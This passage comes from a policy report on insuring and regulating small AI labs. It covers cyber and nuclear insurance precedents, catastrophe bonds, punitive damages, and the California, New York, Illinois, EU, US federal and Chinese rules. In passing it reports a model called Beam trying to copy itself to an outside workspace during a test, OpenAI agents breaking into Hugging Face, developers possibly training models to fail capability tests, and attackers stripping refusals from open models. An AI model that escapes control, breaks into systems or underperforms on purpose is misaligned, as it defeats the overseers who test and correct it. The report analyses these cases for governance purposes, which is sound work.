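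In China, four government bodies told insurers in March 2026 to develop products for priority technologies, including AI. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers claims that AI-generated content infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation. Moonshot may find such insurance useful, but the government is promoting it to speed up the use of AI.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring a risk that changes every few months, and its record is mixed. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, use that record to argue that insurers are unlikely to make AI companies safer. As CSIS summarises their research, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, and they enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms,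 which may have helped finance more attacks.

Trout accepts part of this criticism and adds that some insurers brought in lawyers who kept an investigation's findings from the customer, so that nobody could use them as evidence of negligence. That reduced the customer's legal risk but made another break-in more likely. Trout argues that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they agree on some basic protections to require, such as a second step at login.

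Those protections may not work for AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to insurers, said standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). Kenneally would benefit if insurers believed this, but it is plausible. A second login step does not stop Beam from copying itself to an outside workspace it already has permission to use.

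### Nuclear power

The best evidence about insurers comes from nuclear power, which has few companies and potentially enormous accidents. In the 1950s, American utilities could not buy enough liability insurance to build nuclear plants. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now divides the cost of an accident into layers.

Each plant buys $500 million of cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. The two layers come to about $16 billion, close to the $18 billion in the example. The act limits the industry's liability to that total and leaves any further compensation to Congress. The insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no operator has yet had to pay into the second layer.

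Operators therefore have a direct interest in one another's safety. They also own a mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves. These insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and study how accidents could happen. Trout credits them with part of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. Their share is hard to know because a federal regulator also inspects the plants and can shut them down.

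Insurers also estimated the risk surprisingly well with little data. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, which Trout says turned out to be roughly right. A government report from that time estimated one in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between an incident every four years and one every 200 years. The insurers had their own money at stake, which may have made them less willing to believe the lower estimate.

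### When insurers work as regulators

Scholars have long disagreed about whether insurance makes companies safer. In 2012, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can act much like regulators because they have to study how accidents happen and decide which precautions are worthwhile. Ten years later, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz collected cases in which insurers failed to do this. Some set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking that reduced lawsuits but not accidents.

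*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to explain why both sides found good examples. Insurance always reduces the insured company's own reason to be careful, so it makes the world safer only if the insurer's demands more than make up for this. That is most likely where the company had too little reason to be careful before it was insured. Customers will punish a lab for a chatbot that gives bad answers, but they have much less reason to punish it for a model that helps someone attack a stranger. An insurer's demands can therefore improve safety more in the second case.

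Trout concludes that a single specialised insurer for a few major AI developers would work best. This fits the evidence fairly well. Nuclear insurers covered a few operators for rare disasters, while cyber insurers competed for thousands of customers with frequent, moderate losses. If AI insurers competed, a founder could choose the one that asked the fewest questions.

### Making cover compulsory

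A lab that will never have to pay for most of the harm it might cause has little reason to buy $18 billion of cover, so Trout expects no such insurer to emerge without government help. The government's mildest option is to say it will not object if developers form a mutual insurer. If they do not, it could require cover only for catastrophes and create a shared pool to sell it. Cover from a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, would not meet the requirement. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear operators.

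According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues suggest that the layers for AI might be about $500 million of private cover, then an industry-funded pool worth tens of billions, then government cover above both. The private market could, with difficulty, absorb disasters costing up to the low tens of billions, so $18 billion is possible in principle. But insurers are unwilling to commit that much to a risk they cannot yet judge.

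Investors could provide some of this coverage instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined disaster occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence. If the bonds traded publicly, a sudden fall in price might also warn outsiders that investors were worried about a lab, though they would have little information about a secretive company.

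Whether an insurer has reason to ask about safety also depends on what the law makes a company pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group that had presented insurance as useful in itself. If courts would not hold a lab responsible for what strangers do with its open weights, an insurer could cover that liability for almost nothing and would have no reason to ask about the lab's safety practices.

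### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

In an essay in Noema, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, making it even worse costs the company nothing. To charge companies for risks that nobody could pay for afterwards, Weil proposes that courts impose punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the actual harm, after smaller accidents that the company can afford. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* makes a similar proposal.

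In the example, the lab's assets cover $2 billion of a possible $100 billion, so it leaves an expected

0.01 × $98 billion = $980 million

of harm to other people. Suppose that there is also a 50% chance of a small accident with the same underlying cause. If a court then added $1.96 billion in punitive damages, the lab would expect to pay the full $980 million. A lab that took the precaution would expect to pay less, provided the court adjusted the damages to the remaining risk.

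But those damages would use up nearly everything the lab owns. If the chance of a small accident were 10%, they would have to be $9.8 billion, and the lab would again be unable to pay. The proposal works best when dangerous models frequently show warning signs and their developers are rich. For a small lab, it would probably need to come with compulsory insurance, but standard policies are moving toward excluding punitive damages. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new Insurance Services Office exclusion for them, which took effect in January 2026, and some states, including California, do not allow companies to insure against them. American courts also do not normally award damages for harm that might have happened but did not, so the proposal would need new law or a considerable change in the courts' approach.

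### No loss history, shared failures and small labs

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may show how much courts will make companies pay for one kind of accident, but it gives insurers little help in estimating losses from an epidemic. Loss data would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, and recommend that insurers set prices from tests of the current model.

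Insurers can test models more easily at some small labs than at others. An insurer can download Beam or Inkling and test it without a time limit, but only after its release. At SSI, the insurer would need the same rare access that Nvidia received. Tests can also be wrong. If the insurer in the example mistakenly put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, the precaution would cut the premium by only $9 million, and the lab would not adopt the precaution.

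Correlated losses are a second difficulty. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a given year, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the annual total will almost never exceed $200 million. If all the customers use the same model and the losses come from a single flaw that affects them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. It then has to keep far more money in reserve for the same expected loss.

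That reserve could price small labs out. In the example, the fair premium with the precaution is $90 million a year. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting $18 billion at risk, the premium would rise by $900 million, to about half of the lab's assets. A well-funded lab could conceivably pay that much, since Reflection's lease with SpaceX costs $1.8 billion a year, but it would put most others out of business.

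Shavell warns that insurance requirements may wrongly exclude companies with few assets. Exclusion is sometimes right, since a lab that imposes $1 billion of expected harm a year on others should produce at least that much benefit. But premiums also include a return for investors and a charge for the insurer's uncertainty, which even a safe small lab would have to pay. In an abstract posted on LexBlog, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld makes a related objection to broader liability, arguing that many victims already have health insurance, so the public would pay twice to insure the same injuries.

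A mutual would not remove the problem. If ten developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would have to be able to pay $2 billion, which is everything the lab in the example owns. Larger members could take on more of the cost, but they would then expect to inspect the small labs, which are also their competitors. Such inspections caused less trouble in the nuclear industry because utilities in different states seldom compete for the same customers.

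A requirement to buy insurance could depend on what a model can do. A lab whose model was well behind the strongest open ones would need little cover. A lab that wanted to publish a much more dangerous model would have to buy several years' cover before uploading the weights, because the insurer could not limit the damage afterwards. The founders could still outvote everyone on their board, but they would have to persuade an insurer with its own money at stake that the model was safe enough.

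## Which laws reach a small lab

A founder can refuse an investor, compute provider or insurer whose safety terms are too strict, but has to obey any law that covers the lab. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union covers such models in its AI Act. The three state laws impose no requirements on a lab with little revenue that has trained a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what Thinking Machines used to pretrain Inkling. The AI Act, however, presumes that the same model belongs in its highest category for general-purpose models, those with systemic risk.

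### California's two thresholds

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

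A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run that it intends to use that many. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Both models are almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold, even though the compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. To reach it, Inkling would have needed about eight times as much compute after pretraining as during it. Beam's total would have been about 6.7 × 10^25 even if all 10,500 chips used for its reinforcement learning had run at a full 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second for four weeks.

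Reflection's next model may not be. If its payments to SpaceX rent about 51,000 chips and each does 10^15 useful operations a second, the time needed to reach the threshold is

10^26 ÷ (51,000 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^6 seconds

or about 23 days. Since the law counts a run from its start, Reflection could become a frontier developer months before it announces the model.

The revenue test counts sales but not investment, so SSI could report no revenue despite having raised $7 billion. Affiliates' revenue also counts, but a company is an affiliate only if it controls the lab, is controlled by it or shares its controller. Nvidia's revenue would therefore not count towards SSI's unless Nvidia controlled SSI. A lab whose sales rise sharply in January does not become a large developer until the following January, and it could release several models in that time, as Thinking Machines did when it released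 four in five months.

Whether the law applies also depends on how much compute the company itself has used. On a plain reading, a lab that starts from another company's open weights counts only the compute for the training it adds.

### What a lab owes above 10^26

A small lab that crosses the compute threshold takes on some duties, but far fewer than a large developer.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
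|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish a short transparency report | Add risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it yearly |
| Internal use | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same |
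| Public statements | Say nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | Also say nothing materially false about following the framework |
| Safety staff | Do not punish them for reporting a danger | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Fines under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The short transparency report has seven items, none of them about danger: the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Thinking Machines could probably have met this requirement with Inkling's model card, which gives no results for weapons or hacking.

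SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A small lab that concealed an incident would violate SB 53 but face no fine under it. California's attorney general might be able to sue the lab under the state's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that violate other laws.

Even a large developer does not need the state's permission to train or release a model, but it must follow its own framework. A company that promised to pause after a certain test result and then carried on could be fined up to $1 million, which is about what Reflection pays SpaceX for five hours of computing. A founder might worry more about the publicity than the fine.

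SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the standard that Thinking Machines and Reflection set themselves. Both labs compared their models with existing open models. Under SB 53, a developer can disregard public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A large developer therefore could not excuse its model's advice on viruses by pointing out that Kimi K3 gives the same advice, and new model releases would not loosen the standard.

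### How the bill became narrower

An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered more companies. According to *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Under the earlier threshold, a lab with $200 million in sales and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to meet all the requirements for large developers.

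Even after these changes, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. Anthropic supported it.

The legislature knew the law left gaps, and wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, and the legislature has to pass another law to make them.

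The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Compute meets the first criterion reasonably well but the second less well, because outsiders mostly have to guess how much is used for reinforcement learning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

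### New York and Illinois

According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version of the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models, with no revenue test. It also counted some cheaper models that a developer had trained to reproduce a frontier model's abilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

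Amendments replaced much of the text of New York's RAISE Act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law on 6 July. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found the definitions in the three laws nearly identical and reported that OpenAI had endorsed the approach as the basis for a national standard.

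| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
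| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Disclosure of owners | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, yearly |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a private company to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. At SSI or Reflection, this would fill a gap by showing officials who the main owners are, though not necessarily how many votes each share carries. Neither lab has to file until it becomes a large developer.

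New York's law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could ask covered companies for more detail without another vote in the legislature, but changing the law's definitions would probably require one.

Illinois has gone furthest. It is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not own a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether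 senior staff have real authority to carry them out. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

An auditor with these powers could find out whether a founder had overruled the safety lead. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and does not have to run a new test of the model. The company can release the model whatever the auditor finds.

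Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have effectively set a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three. If so, that standard leaves out small labs nationwide. Moving from San Francisco to New York would not change a small lab's obligations under these laws, because both states exempt it in the same way.

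### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue. Inkling's pretraining alone exceeds that threshold.

Beam's training compute may be above or below the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's guidelines count reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Beam's total would be just under the threshold if its chips did useful work at 10% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, and just over it at 11%. An outsider cannot tell which side Beam is on, and a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would have some room to choose a lower estimate.

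A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or its number of users.

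The EU AI Act excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, largely because anyone can inspect a model they can download. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because people who can download a dangerous model can also misuse it. Being free does not exempt Inkling either, because a company can place a free product on the European market.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Inkling came out 18 days before that date, and Beam and the Inkling 2 models came out after it. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself and fine its developer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a lab without revenue can be fined up to €15 million.

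The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the American laws above contains such a power. The Commission could use it to stop the European release of a model that runs as an online service, but it comes too late for open weights that people have already downloaded. The Act does not cover research on a model before the developer places it on the European market, so SSI can keep working in private without having to give the Commission a risk assessment.

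The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, in a package known as the digital omnibus. The proposal would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices. It would not change the 10^25 presumption.

### A medium-sized company with $7 billion

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Commission's Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. The code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways. These companies can also ask the Commission's AI Office for help, for instance with arranging outside evaluations.

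A lab that has raised billions can still count as small or medium-sized under EU law if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. SSI has just over 50 employees and no known product, so it would meet the headcount and turnover limits even with $7 billion in the bank. Reflection, with around 230 staff, is close to the headcount limit. If it exceeds that limit, it may still count as a "small mid-cap", a newer category for companies with fewer than 750 staff. The code gives these companies similar help.

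A lab's ownership could stop it from counting as a small company. If another company holds at least a quarter of the lab's capital or votes, part of that company's staff and turnover counts toward the lab's totals. Venture capital funds are largely exempt from this rule, but Nvidia is not one, so a large enough Nvidia stake in SSI could make SSI count as a big company.

Labs that qualify for the easier terms must still test their models. The terms seem sensible for a company of thirty people with a modest budget, but a lab that can pay $150 million a month for chips can afford an evaluator without them.

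The code is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as smaller developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Thinking Machines, SSI, Reflection and Moonshot were not on it, though the three Western labs had not yet released a model. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

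### Voluntary checks in Washington

No federal statute requires an American company to have a model approved before release. The federal government instead relies on agreements, mostly with large companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026).

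On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies look for software vulnerabilities together, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. The administration presented the framework to leading companies in August and decided not to publish it.

Most of what outsiders know about the federal government's AI rulebook comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rulebook covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither term clearly. A developer can give officials a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time, officials keep it in a secure environment, and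 the company's own staff have limited access.

The limit on staff access is unusual because few rules cover how a company uses a model before releasing it. A month is also much longer than the 11 or 12 days that outsiders had before the weights of Beam and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. But the framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including everything Thinking Machines and Reflection have released. It might apply to SSI if SSI trains a closed model at the frontier and volunteers.

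Small labs were unhappy about the exclusion. Some told Nolan that customers might choose closed models because the government had reviewed them. Others did not know whether they were allowed to submit a model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others sent Trump a letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asking him to publish the framework. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would move oversight of frontier AI to a civilian agency.

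On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

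The companies have since set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring outside auditors and dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

No small lab signed the accord. If one did, the promise of board oversight would do little to constrain a founder who can outvote the board. The administration has considered giving the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Such a rule might not cover small labs, and the six signatories will probably have more say in its scope than Reflection will.

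### China's filing rules

Moonshot is subject to Chinese rules that apply regardless of a company's revenue or compute. Since August 2023, a Chinese company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Officials can keep an unregistered service off the market.

China's rules give its government more control over a release than any American agency has. But the assessment they require focuses on a model's output, such as political subversion or discrimination, much more than on whether the model could help someone attack a computer network. The rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a Chinese lab that kept its models private, as SSI does, would also fall outside them.

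### Should small developers be exempt?

The usual argument for an exemption is that compliance has fixed costs. Suppose writing a framework, assessing the risks and paying an auditor costs $2 million a year. That is 40% of a startup's $5 million budget, but about 0.1% of the cost of Reflection's lease with SpaceX. The startup might give up, leaving the market to companies like Google. California's legislature had this in mind when it wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

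It is also reasonable to fear that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Only a few of them were there when officials presented the federal framework. A duty that takes one person at OpenAI a week could occupy a small lab's whole safety staff and take time away from testing.

The startup example also shows a flaw in a revenue test, which puts the startup with $5 million in the same category as SSI with $7 billion. The test is also least likely to cover labs that give away their weights, an irreversible step, because those labs may earn little from their most widely used models.

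Beam's pathogen score and Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills suggest that a company's revenue is also a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that DeepSeek's models were below the compute threshold even though they were far easier to hijack in government tests than comparable American models.

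The cost of compliance is a better argument for giving small labs lighter paperwork than for exempting them from all duties. A serious incident report takes a few hours to write. A rule requiring labs to publish test results before releasing weights would have added almost no work for Reflection, which published its results anyway. The same rule would have required Thinking Machines to fill a gap in Inkling's model card.

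### Choosing a trigger

A law can cover companies based on their revenue, training compute, research spending or what their models can do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for basing coverage on the company and its research spending instead of on individual models. The table applies each approach to the three Western labs, with an assumed spending threshold of $1 billion a year.

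| Trigger | SSI | Reflection | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over $500 million in 2025 | No | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Training compute over 10^26 | Not known | Not Beam, but possibly its next model | Not Inkling |
| Training compute over 10^25 | Not known | Beam is near the line | Yes, Inkling |
| Research and computing over $1 billion a year | Probably, as its new chips arrive | Yes, from its SpaceX lease alone | Probably from 2027 |
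| Better than experts on the pathogen test | Only a test could show | Yes | Yes |

Revenue is easy to verify but has almost no connection with danger. It measures a company's ability to pay, though badly for companies that rely on investment.

Training compute is a better guide, and a company can plan for it, but any fixed threshold goes out of date. If developers keep getting more ability from the same compute, as Thinking Machines seems to have done with Inkling 2 Small, models below the current threshold of 10^26 operations will become more dangerous each year. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover Inkling now, but it would also cover more and more harmless models as chips get cheaper.

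A spending test would cover all three labs fairly soon, and it is the only test likely to cover SSI before it releases anything. It would leave out the startup with $5 million. A company also knows its budget before it starts a training run. But the test could also cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software. A lab could try to stay below the limit by paying for chips with shares, so the law would have to count chips at their market price. New York's original $100 million test was a version of this, and Reflection now spends more than that on chips every month. But that test applied only to companies that had trained a frontier model, so Beam would not have brought Reflection under it.

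Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what the law is meant to control. But someone has to run them before anyone knows whether the law applies, and a developer that wanted to avoid its duties could test half-heartedly or train the model to fail.

Triggers based on spending, compute and a model's abilities work better together. A law could use spending or a low compute threshold to decide which developers must run a short set of tests under an outside evaluator, and reserve the expensive duties for models that do badly. A startup whose model did well would then pay for a few days of testing at most. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) would have to let an evaluator oversee tests of its models even if it never sold anything. The EU already combines a compute threshold with the power to designate models based on their abilities, although developers do much of the testing themselves.

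### What safety staff can report

A regulator that never visits a lab depends on the lab's employees to report dangers. SB 53 forbids any frontier developer, large or small, to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report.

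For a small lab that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the whistleblower protections are the strongest part of SB 53 because they do not rely on fines. They also apply to the company's smaller models. But they cover only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which at a company of fifty may be one or two employees. An engineer without those duties who noticed a problem would not be covered. The law also does not protect reports to a journalist or to an external evaluator such as METR.

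These protections don't apply below 10^26 operations, so an employee there has to rely on general law. California protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, so there may be nothing to report if no law forbids a release. New York's general whistleblower law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whatever the employer's size. An employee in Reflection's New York office may therefore be better protected than a colleague in California with the same evidence.

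Large developers in California and Illinois must share complaints from their anonymous channel with their officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a complaint accuses. The rule does not apply to small labs, where it would be more useful than at large ones. At a lab where the founder can win every vote, it would at least inform the other directors of the complaints.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

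The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, but the three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, the developer has to report the theft only once it results in death or bodily injury, which could be months later.

Deception by a model is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Beam's attempts to copy itself took place in such a test, so they would not have qualified even if Beam had been above the compute threshold. The exception is understandable, since developers might stop looking for bad behaviour if they had to report whatever they found, but it lets companies keep the most informative results secret.

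Singer and Phillips-Robins think the high bar spares companies work but may leave governments less able to deal with later harms. A duty to report thefts and near misses confidentially would give officials earlier warning. SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of public records, so reporting would do a lab little commercial harm.

### Examiners inside the lab

An annual audit would also come too late for many releases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises nuclear power plants more closely, with at least two resident inspectors at each plant who can enter the control room without an appointment. Anthropic invited the METR staff now working inside the company, but a statute could give public examiners the same access without the company's consent.

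Two examiners at a lab of fifty people could read the incident log, attend the meeting that decides on a release, and ask why someone had changed a risk rating. The government would have to find people with the right skills, at salaries far below what the labs pay, and keep them from becoming too friendly with the lab staff they see every day. SSI would object that examiners could leak its research, but bank examiners also handle secrets worth billions.

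Examiners could stop a release only if the law let them or their agency order a delay. Even without that power, they would solve the problem of information arriving late. None of the three state laws gives officials a general right to enter a lab, and if a state created such a right only for large developers, it would not cover any of the three labs discussed here.

### Suing without a threshold

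General laws on negligence and unsafe conduct apply to companies of any size. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Such a claim does not depend on a company's annual revenue or the amount of computation used to train its models, so a state could bring a similar case against a lab of fifty people.

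A lawsuit can also force a private company to disclose records it would never publish. If SSI's model broke into someone's network, the state could demand test results, internal messages and the names of those who approved the model's use. The founders' voting control would not let them refuse. The possibility of such demands might persuade a careful founder to have the model tested and to keep proof of the testing.

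But the state needs something to sue over. It filed about four months after the break-in, which OpenAI had already disclosed, and a judgment could take years. The state would find it harder to connect a lab with the harm if a stranger had downloaded an open model, removed its refusals and used it in an attack, because the lab would argue that the attacker was responsible.
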